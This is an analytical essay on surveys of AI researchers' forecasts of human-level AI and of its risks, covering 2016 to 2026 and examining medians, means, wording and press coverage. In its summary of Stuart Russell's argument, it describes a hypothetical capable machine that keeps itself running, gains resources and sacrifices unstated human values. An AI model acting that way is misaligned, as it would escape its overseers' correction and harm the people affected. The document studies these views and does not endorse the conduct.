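Even if every forecast for a narrow task had been correct, that would also not show whether to trust the survey's date of 2061 for every task more than its date of 2138 for every occupation. The respondents who did well on poker belonged to the same group that gave both dates. AI Impacts noted that it is unclear whether people approached the narrow tasks more as they approached the question about HLMI or the one about occupations.

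## What the 2016 respondents said about risk and safety research

Grace and colleagues asked everyone in the survey how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, separately from when it would arrive. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100 percentage points among five outcomes. The question received 355 answers.

| Outcome | Example on the form | Median probability |
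|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | Rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% |
| On balance good | – | 25% |
| More or less neutral | – | 20% |
| On balance bad | – | 10% |
| Extremely bad | Human extinction | 5% |

The medians total 80%, although the form told each respondent to make the five answers total 100%. Medians need not total 100% even when every respondent's answers do. If three people are each certain of a different outcome, every outcome gets 0% from at least two of them, so all five medians are 0%. For the same reason, the 10% and the 5% cannot be added to get a median chance of 15% for a bad outcome. Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex gives 40% for the neutral outcome, which would bring the total to 100%, but the paper gives 20%.

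Grace and colleagues wrote that respondents thought HLMI was likely to have positive outcomes. The medians give this some support, since the two good outcomes total 56% when all five medians are scaled to add up to 100%. But scaled medians only roughly approximate averages, and 56% is not a large majority.

### Why the 5% cannot be compared with the earlier 18%

The 2016 median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome can't be compared directly with the 18% that Müller and Bostrom reported, because the 18% is a mean. The difference therefore doesn't show that researchers had become much calmer by 2016. Alexander listed both sets of figures together and thought the 2016 answers looked much like those of the TOP100, but the TOP100's 8% is also a mean.

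Suppose ten researchers put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 11.3%, more than half of which comes from the last researcher's answer.

The median does not show how worried the most worried respondents were. In 2016, about 3% of respondents, or some eleven people, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more (Grace 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*). The mean can also mislead, because a few very high answers can raise it well above what most respondents believe.

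The 2016 respondents' median answer was 5%, and 3% of them answered 50% or more, so their mean could have been anywhere from about 4% to 29%. They could have been less worried on average than the TOP100 or more worried than Müller and Bostrom's whole sample. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, the median was again 5% and the mean was 14%. The 2016 mean was probably lower, since the share who answered 50% or more was three times as large in 2022.

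The two surveys also described the worst outcome differently. Müller and Bostrom called it an existential catastrophe, while the 2016 form gave human extinction only as an example. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), a blog post about the 2016 survey, suggested that some respondents might have meant something much milder, such as AI researchers losing their jobs. Later surveys asked explicitly about extinction.

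### What would follow HLMI

Respondents also said how likely they thought two kinds of rapid change were, again assuming that HLMI would exist. These are the medians that AI Impacts published:

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence dramatically speeds up global technological improvement, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |

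Few respondents expected machines to far surpass humans soon after reaching human level, but their estimates varied widely. The middle half put the chance of vastly better machines within two years of that point at between 1% and 25%, and the chance of a technological speed-up in the same period at between 5% and 50%. The higher figures for technology make sense, because large numbers of machines no cleverer than people could still do a lot of research.

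The thirty-year median of 50% matches that of the TOP100, but the questions were different. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, while the 2016 team asked about all of them, which is a harder standard to meet. But the 2016 team counted machines as "vastly better" if they were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so someone who expected computing costs to keep falling could give a high answer without expecting machines to become any more intelligent.

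The team then presented a short version of the argument for an "intelligence explosion". If AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. In less than five years, this feedback could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. Respondents rated the chance that the argument was broadly correct:

| Answer | Share |
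|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

29% thought the argument likely to be right and 50% thought it unlikely. Alexander split the middle band in half and estimated that about 40% considered it more likely right than wrong. He couldn't reconcile this with the median probability of 10% for vastly better machines within two years, and wondered whether respondents knew what "intelligence explosion" meant.

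They did not need to know, because the question as AI Impacts prints it doesn't contain the phrase. The question also concerns faster technology instead of vastly better machines, allows five years instead of two, and includes only the claim that the feedback "could" have this effect. The question about a technological speed-up within two years is a closer match, and its answers fit reasonably well, since at least a quarter of respondents gave that a 50% chance or more.

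### Three questions about Stuart Russell's argument

On the page about safety, some respondents read a passage by Russell on why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Russell sets aside the idea that machines might become conscious and worries about machines that are very good at making decisions. In plain words, his argument is:

1. People have to give such a machine a goal, and the goal may not match human values, which are very hard to specify.
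2. A sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and to gain resources and computing power, because these help it to finish its task.
3. Anything that people care about but left out of the goal may end up at an extreme value.

Russell states the last step mathematically. If the machine controls *n* quantities and its goal depends on only *k* of them, it has no reason to protect the other *n* − *k* and will sacrifice any of them for a slight gain in the *k*. For example, a machine told to maximise a farm's wheat harvest, with no mention of the river, would drain the river for one more sack of wheat. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

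The respondents who read the passage answered three questions. Some rows don't total 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Lowest two answers | Middle answer | Highest two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not an important one 19% | Yes, moderately important 31% | Yes, very important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
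| How valuable is it to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less 22%, less 41% | As valuable 28% | More 7%, much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier 7%, easier 19% | As hard 42% | Harder 23%, much harder 10% |

70% said that the argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance. The answer options probably raised this figure, because three of the five, including the middle one, began with "yes", so anyone who picked the middle for lack of a firm opinion counts towards the 70%. Of all respondents, 39% called the problem at least very important, 30% said it was unimportant or not real, and the rest chose the middle answer. Agreement may also have been higher because respondents had just read Russell's case without any reply to it. The paper's table may understate their agreement, since it labels the answer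 chosen by 34% "an important problem", while AI Impacts' copy of the question has "a very important problem".

However, about 63% of respondents thought working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. This is better evidence for Etzioni's later claim that it was too early to worry than anything in his own poll, because the 2016 question was specifically about the value of the work "today". It doesn't show that respondents thought nobody should do the work, since a researcher can rank a problem below most others and still be glad that a few colleagues have taken it up.

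The 70% and the 63% are compatible, because an important problem can wait if it is decades away or if nobody yet knows how to approach it. Alexander understood the answers in this way. Bayesian Investor also thought the most likely explanation was that researchers expected the risk to be easier to handle later, once they had built better tools for examining neural networks. The post attributes 30% to 60% of the puzzle to this belief, which is a guess and not a measurement. It also considers several other reasons:

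- Researchers may think the problem is easy. The answers on difficulty count against this, since only 26% thought it easier than other problems in AI.
- They may think nothing can be done. Grace likewise warned that a person who gives catastrophe a high probability may not support safety research, because she may think the situation hopeless.
- They may see that their colleagues are calm and assume that the colleagues have a good reason.
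- They may judge that the work would cost them too much. If a researcher faces a 50% risk of losing her job and has a 0.01% chance of averting a 5% risk of extinction, the work is worthwhile to her only if she values humanity at least 100,000 times as much as the job.

The published answers can't decide among these, because the team didn't ask respondents why they had ranked the problem as they did.

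### How much safety research society should want

Other respondents answered a general question about AI safety research instead of reading Russell's passage. Each group probably had about 150 people, so chance alone could move a result by seven or eight percentage points.

The team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it did at the time. Five per cent answered "much less", 6% "less", 41% "about the same", 35% "more" and 12% "much more". These figures, from the paper's table, add up to 47% who wanted more and 11% who wanted less. Grace and colleagues give 48% and 12% in the text, possibly because they added the exact shares before rounding.

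The kind of research these respondents wanted more of is less clear, because the team defined safety research broadly, as any AI-related research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. The examples included work on long-term existential risks, methods that make machine learning easier for people to interpret, mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, and research on policies to spread the benefits of AI. A researcher who wanted more reliable driverless cars but did not take human extinction seriously as a topic could have answered "much more".

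The answers also depend on how much safety research each respondent believed there was. Someone who had never come across any might ask for more without wanting very much. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a later survey in which 68% of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety, again broadly defined.

### Broad support or little concern?

In June 2017 Grace wrote that there was "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". She thought the survey confirmed that concern about AI risk had become mainstream in the field. Someone who disagreed could use the same questions to argue that researchers were not very worried.

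| Question | Result that suggests concern | Result that suggests calm |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" | Medians of 20% and 25% for the two good outcomes |
| Intelligence explosion | 50% gave the argument at least an about even chance | 50% thought it unlikely |
| Importance of Russell's problem | 70% at least moderately important | 5% among the most important in the field |
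| Value of working on it now | 36% at least as valuable as other problems | 63% less valuable |
| Priority of safety research | 47% wanted more, 11% less | 52% wanted the same or less |

Grace based her reading on the median of 5% and on three shares, 70%, 36% and 47%, which she rounded to "two thirds", "a third" and "nearly half". She reported all four figures fairly. But "a third say it is at least as valuable" and "nearly two thirds say it is less valuable" describe the same result, and most people would draw a different lesson from the second wording. She left out the answers on the intelligence explosion, which matter to some well-known arguments about AI risk, including Bostrom's.

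Whether respondents supported the "conclusions" depends on the conclusion. More safety research had the support of 47%, far more than the 11% who wanted less but short of a majority. Only about 8% agreed that AI researchers should treat Russell's problem as more pressing than their other work. Support for the "premises" is also hard to assess, because the team asked about Russell's argument as a whole and never asked whether, for instance, a capable machine would try to gain resources. The paper has a similar weakness, in that one heading states as a finding that society should prioritise research on minimising the risks, while the text below it reports that 48% of respondents wanted this.

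Of the respondents, 70% accepted that there was a real problem, and those who wanted more safety research outnumbered those who wanted less by about four to one. Concluding from the 63% that researchers dismissed the risk is therefore as selective as the more alarmed reading.

Alexander reproduced nearly the whole table and described both readings. In the fairest short account of the results from 2017, he wrote that between a large minority and a small majority of experts agreed with the arguments about AI risk, but very few considered it an emergency. He added that people who say real AI researchers don't believe in safety research were now "just empirically wrong", which is correct if "safety research" has the survey's broad meaning.

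Alexander's attempt to combine the answers was less reliable. He multiplied the 50% who, he believed, saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years by the 40% who favoured the intelligence-explosion argument and the 70% who accepted Russell's, and estimated that 14% of experts held all three views. The 50% was a mistake because it came from the averaged curve, not from a count of people. Multiplying also assumes that the three opinions are unrelated. Without that assumption, even his own figures would allow the share who held all three to be anything from 0% to 40%. Alexander acknowledged that he lacked the individual answers and that his estimate was rough.

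He also compared the respondents to people who agree that a poor family's necessities matter more than their own luxuries but keep buying luxuries. The comparison would suit researchers who thought the work was urgent but did something else. But most of these respondents said the work was less valuable than work on other problems, so they may have been acting on what they believed.

### Is the concern a misunderstanding?

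The team asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, with five answers from "almost entirely" to "hardly at all". About a third of the sample, 118 people, replied. *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace, 2017) reported that most of them thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings. Neither side in 2017 quoted this question much. Seventy-four of the 118 also described the misunderstandings they thought most important. One person at AI Impacts sorted these descriptions into categories and another checked the sorting.

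| Misunderstanding | Times named |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away human-level AI is at the present rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating what AI can do now | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting machines to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| Relying too much on fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
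| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Relying on poor reporting | 5 |

The remaining answers fell into smaller groups or a mixed group. In these answers, two people thought the public overestimated how far away strong AI was, and two thought the public underestimated risks to society as a whole. Some answers counted in more than one category.

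Grace thought that three of the categories, with 32 mentions in total, expressed the same view, that AI looks impressive in the few cases people hear about but often fails on slight variations of them, and that nobody knows how to build a general system. She wrote that it would be shocking if she were right and researchers were wrong about the state of their own field, and she tentatively concluded that general AI was further off than she had thought.

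She was less ready to defer to them on social questions such as unemployment or conflict with machines, which social scientists had not settled either. She also suspected that some respondents had misjudged the disagreement. AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they suppose that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. This would misdescribe Bostrom and Muehlhauser, who both expected HLMI later than researchers tended to.

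Several of the misunderstandings don't apply to Russell's argument. He explicitly ruled out consciousness, and the machine he describes causes harm by following its instructions too closely, not by going outside its programming.

The question's main weakness is that "people's concerns" covers everyone from Russell to tabloid journalists writing about killer robots. A researcher who shared Russell's concern could have answered "almost entirely" with the tabloids in mind. Grace made this point herself and added that the answers do not imply respondents were unconcerned. But they suggest that many researchers thought poorly of the public debate, which fits the remarks some AAAI fellows had made to Etzioni a few months earlier.

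### How the 5% was reported

The abstract of the paper's May 2018 version doesn't mention the question about outcomes. Most people who heard of the 5% figure probably learned of it from the press, blogs or AI Impacts' own posts.

Journalists mostly treated the 5% figure as reassuring, and AI Impacts noted in its record of the coverage that they usually described it as low. The Daily Mail considered it relatively good news, as did the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma, which then explained why AI might not be too dangerous. New Scientist found it less alarming than the high chance of major social change.

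A few outlets focused on the risks instead. According to AI Impacts, Axios emphasised them, and TechRepublic's three main lessons included that a global catastrophe was possible and that people should guard against it. The online magazine Inverse introduced the 5% probability as "the scary part" and then reported that 48% wanted more research on reducing the risks. It also wrote that researchers gave these probabilities "on average", although the figures are medians.

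These outlets agreed on the number but disagreed about how to judge it. As a prediction, 5% is low, since the median respondent thought it 95% likely that HLMI would not turn out extremely badly, but it is very high for a risk of something like human extinction. Grace argued that it deserves special note whenever scientists give a project they know well a 5% chance of an outcome about that bad, though she allowed that it might not be so surprising and might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something".

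That doubt is reasonable. A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely, but doesn't want to rule it out, may write 5% because it is a small round number, when on reflection she would have said 0.1%, which is fifty times smaller. Her answer would look the same in the survey data as that of someone who had thought about the matter and meant 5%.

Readers could also easily mistake the 5% for a share of people. It is a median, meaning that half of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. Grace was still correcting this mistake in 2023, when she pointed out that "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes" would be a much less alarming result. That statement would also have been close to the truth, since 3% of the 2016 respondents thought such an outcome at least as likely as not.

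In its introduction to a podcast interview with Grace about the dates forecast in the survey, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that she considered such forecasts only weak evidence. The guesses about outcomes are even harder to assess. People have scored several of the forecasts for narrow tasks that have come due, but there is no comparable record of how well AI researchers predict the amount of harm a technology will do.

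## Surveys that repeated the questions, 2017 to 2026

Seven months after the 2016 survey closed, Walsh asked other researchers a similar question about when human-level AI would arrive. Further surveys followed in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and most reused the 2016 wording. They help show which disputed findings were specific to one sample or time, and which came from the way people answer such questions.

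### Did the AGI participants make the dates too early?

Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, Walsh asked three groups about HLMI, using Müller and Bostrom's definition. The first group had published at two general AI conferences, and the second consisted of robotics researchers. The third group consisted of readers of The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. These readers reached the survey through a link in an article about a poker program that had beaten top players.

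| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (200) | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers (101) | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation (548) | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller–Bostrom survey, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller–Bostrom survey, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

For even odds, the AI authors' median was 21 years later than that of the whole Müller–Bostrom sample, while the lay readers' was within a year of it. This difference gives only partial support to Walsh's suspicion that AGI researchers had made the earlier dates too early. Without the AGI participants, Müller and Bostrom's median would have moved only to about 2048–2050, which accounts for less than half of the difference. The TOP100's date was also 11 years earlier than that of Walsh's AI authors.

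The order of Walsh's questions may explain some of the remaining difference. His respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades before giving dates for HLMI. In the 2016 survey, people who considered particular jobs beforehand gave much later dates. But the lay readers judged the same 70 occupations and still gave 2039, so judging occupations first doesn't lead everyone to give late dates. Walsh's sample may also have been unusual, but nobody can check this because he reported no response rates.

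Walsh's 90% dates for the experts are less reliable than the others. Respondents chose from a list whose last options were 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and he estimated the medians by interpolating between the nearest dates. A median of 2109 or 2118 therefore depends on what year he assigned to "after 2100".

Walsh's definition was looser than the one Grace and colleagues used, though they called the two questions almost identical. A looser definition should have produced earlier dates, but the AI researchers Walsh surveyed gave a median of 2061, slightly later than the 2057 that Grace took as the comparable median from the 2016 survey. Either Walsh's respondents were more cautious, or researchers give much the same date whichever definition they read.

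### A date that stayed near 2060 until 2023

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the definition made little difference. They invited 2,652 authors from the two conferences that the 2016 team had used, and 524 replied. Many skipped the forecasting questions, so the date for HLMI comes from 289 people. HLMI here meant that machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost. This is easier than "every task", yet the respondents' 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers analysed in the same way.

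Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 respondents from 2016 and asked about HLMI in its original, stricter sense. They matched the answers of 49 people across the two surveys. The 50% date for these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. The result is weak evidence either way on whether individuals had become more cautious.

Two patterns from 2016 clearly recurred. Respondents who had studied in Asia predicted waits 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. The fixed-probabilities question produced waits 57% shorter than the fixed-years question.

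From June to August 2022, AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions and received 738 replies. The 50% date for HLMI was 2059, or 2060 after the team corrected its data processing. The date had hardly moved in six years, so the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to under 40. This counts against the idea that researchers always put human-level AI the same number of years away, since the date would then have been six years later than in the 2016 survey.

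*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 respondents from the autumn of 2023, in which the 50% date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The team had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but found that this made no notable difference to opinions. The mix of question forms can't explain the change either. Respondents who supplied probabilities usually give later dates, but even they put a 50% chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

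Why they changed their minds is less clear. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents still thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Axiom announced its accepted proofs less than three years after the survey.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio's article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, 18 years after the survey.

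The answers were more than 18 months old when the results appeared. The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team samples from. It is unclear whether this makes the forecast date earlier or later.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that such dates also depend on how the analyst fits and combines the curves. For the 2019 answers, Zhang and colleagues' method hardly changed the 50% date but made the combined curve steeper, so the choice of method affects the 10% and 90% dates more.

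### Every task against every occupation

The contradiction between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour appeared in all four AI Impacts surveys. The last column of the table shows the predicted wait for full automation divided by the predicted wait for HLMI.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
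| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Respondents now give earlier dates for both than they did in 2016, and the gap between them has shrunk in years but grown in proportion. The gap has appeared in four samples, so it can't be an accident of the 2016 sample.

In their report on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the two questions got different answers. They pointed out that, besides the list of jobs that comes before the full automation question, only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The people asked about full automation may therefore have allowed for wars or other disasters. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and instead estimated when employers would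 adopt the machines. The 2023 survey kept the list of jobs, so it can't show which explanation is right either.

The 2023 team also sorted into categories the jobs that respondents thought machines would automate last. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Management had 49. Many respondents expected work close to their own to be among the last automated, which fits Alexander's explanation of the late date forecast for automating AI research.

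### What the extinction questions measured

From 2022, AI Impacts repeated the 2016 question about outcomes and also asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents received different versions of the direct question, all of which appear in the report on the 2023 survey.

| Cause named in the question | 2022: mean (median) | 2023: mean (median) |
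|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% (5%) | 16.2% (5%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 20.5% (10%) | 19.4% (10%) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | – | 14.4% (5%) |

The 5% and the 16.2% describe the same answers, so a journalist could report either one accurately and give readers a very different impression.

The answers also contain a contradiction much like the one between tasks and occupations. In both years, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because it is one of the ways the second could happen. With the sample sizes and spreads reported for 2023, chance would produce a difference in means that large less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to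 imagine.

The answer format mattered even more. When respondents in 2023 divided points among five outcomes of HLMI, they gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%. Later in the same questionnaire, their answers for extinction or disempowerment averaged between 14% and 19%, although they no longer had to assume that HLMI would exist. The two questions don't cover exactly the same events, since AI could do terrible harm before HLMI exists, but most of the difference more likely arises because dividing points among five outcomes makes people consider the good ones too.

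Whether concern seems to have fallen also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction from future AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The median was 5% for both questions in both years. Zhang and colleagues had found a median of 2% for "extremely bad" in 2019, so the median for that question has varied little, allowing for people's tendency to answer in round numbers.

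Round numbers also make the 2024 result look more dramatic than it is. According to Portfolio, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When many people answer 5% and many others answer 10%, a small change in how many people give each answer can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across all three versions of the question combined. In 2023, the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version.

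Another doubt about the 5%, which Grace herself raised in 2017, is whether people mean the small probabilities they give. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of extinction from AI almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replied that someone who meant a tiny number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She added that respondents who had thought more about the effects of very advanced machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good reasons to doubt that the true median is a millionth of the reported figure, but they don't show that respondents could distinguish a 5% risk from a 2% risk.

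### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that made respondents assume someone would eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted researchers to analyse each risk and benefit carefully instead of asking people how worried they were.

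He is right about the five-outcome question if someone quotes the result without the assumption it depends on. But the direct questions about extinction do not include that assumption, and their averages were higher, so removing it would not have made the published figures less alarming. The higher averages could still support his broader complaint that asking about extinction makes it seem like a serious possibility.

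Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The version of the question about loss of control partly addresses this complaint, but it does not specify what the systems would do.

Grace replied in Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. That justifies including the subject, but does not answer the objection to assuming HLMI. She doesn't discuss that objection in her later FAQ either, where she mainly defends the survey against the charge that people worried about AI were more likely to reply.

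Her defence is convincing on the question of people who leave partway. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, so few can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. This is much better than in 2016, when about a quarter of those who agreed to take part left before the question about outcomes. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have used their views on risk to decide whether to open the survey.

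Grace looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so it is very unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the figure. This result doesn't show how people like Dietterich would have answered, because the subgroup excludes anyone who has thought hard about the subject and dismisses it.

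Only 15% of those contacted took the survey in 2023, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts says such rates are normal for very large surveys, but the results could still be heavily biased. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve used it, and two mentioned concern about the effects of such research. These twelve explanations, like the three late replies Müller and Bostrom obtained in 2013, are too few to show what the researchers who did not respond think.

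### Important, hard and still not urgent

The later surveys also repeated the 2016 questions about safety research. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a share of 68% in a 2019 survey, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT, although that survey described safety differently, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. If the amount of safety research grew between 2019 and 2023, the similar shares in those years would mean that researchers wanted more of it in 2023 than they had in 2019.

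The share of respondents who thought Russell's argument pointed to a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field, also rose, from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. The share who thought the problem harder than others in AI rose from 33% to 57%. But respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on the problem today than on other problems in AI. This pattern had puzzled people in 2017, and it persisted even though the expected date of HLMI had come forward by more than a decade. If researchers had ranked the problem low mainly because HLMI was far away, the earlier date should have weakened the pattern.

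Respondents' expectations about what would follow HLMI hardly changed. The median chances of a dramatic speed-up in technology were the same in 2022 and 2023 as in 2016, and the median probability of machines vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI rose only from 50% to 60%. Many respondents also still thought poorly of the public debate. In 2023, 55% attributed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

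Researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower progress, and 29% said the current speed.

A University College London survey, which received more than 4,000 replies, gives a less alarming picture. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". According to Portfolio, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, notes that the response rate was 4%.

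These results are compatible with the AI Impacts surveys. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name misinformation first because she already sees it happening. A question about people's main concern doesn't measure whether they have other concerns, so Karanam's headline has a fault similar to Etzioni's in 2016.

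### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, instead surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, asking them to forecast AI's abilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Because the panel makes many short-term forecasts, researchers should eventually be able to see whose answers deserve more weight.

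In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

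An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and reach even odds only some years later, so 2050 is not a 50% date in the sense the other surveys use. The panel was therefore more cautious than the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2024, even though its definition leaves out surgery, plumbing and other physical work. However, the definition also requires machines to outdo very good professionals instead of ordinary workers, and it refers to occupations, for which respondents have given much later dates than for tasks.

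The panel's questions about what other panellists will say have led to a familiar confusion between probabilities and shares of people. The institute first reported one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would say a rapid scenario best matched events. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

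The institute has also asked about harm. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a question from the late spring of 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This threshold is much lower than extinction, but it excludes a permanent loss of human power in which few people die, so the results can't be compared directly with those of AI Impacts.

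The panel's results also differ from Walsh's finding about lay people. In 2017, readers of The Conversation expected HLMI more than two decades earlier than the experts did. In the panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio. Walsh's readers had chosen to read an article about AI and were unusually well educated, so they may not have represented the public. Experts' expectations had also risen a great deal since 2017.

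### The surveys side by side

The "extremely bad" risk figures below all assume that HLMI will exist. The "extinction" figures do not, and they include similarly severe disempowerment.

| Survey | Who answered | Standard for the AI | Type of question | 50% date | Risk figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 replies from four groups, 29 of them from the TOP100 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Fixed probabilities | 2040, median (TOP100: 2050) | Existential catastrophe if HLMI exists: 18% mean (TOP100: 8%) |
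| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | Superintelligence | Choice of four answers | None; 92.5% chose "more than 25 years" or "never" | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Both forms | 2061, averaged curves | Extremely bad: 5% median |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI authors and 101 roboticists | As Müller and Bostrom | Fixed probabilities, with a list of years | 2061 and 2065, medians | Not asked |
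| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 machine learning authors on dates, 373 people on risk | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | Both forms | 2060, curve from median parameters | Extremely bad: 2% median |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 machine learning authors | As in 2016 | Both forms | 2060, averaged curves | Extremely bad: 5% median, 14% mean. Extinction: 5% median, 15.7% mean |
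| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six AI venues | As in 2016 | Both forms | 2047, averaged curves | Extremely bad: 5% median, 9% mean. Extinction: 5% median, 16.2% mean |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 authors from six AI venues | As in 2016 | Both forms | 2042, combined forecast | Extinction: 10% median, 18.3% mean |
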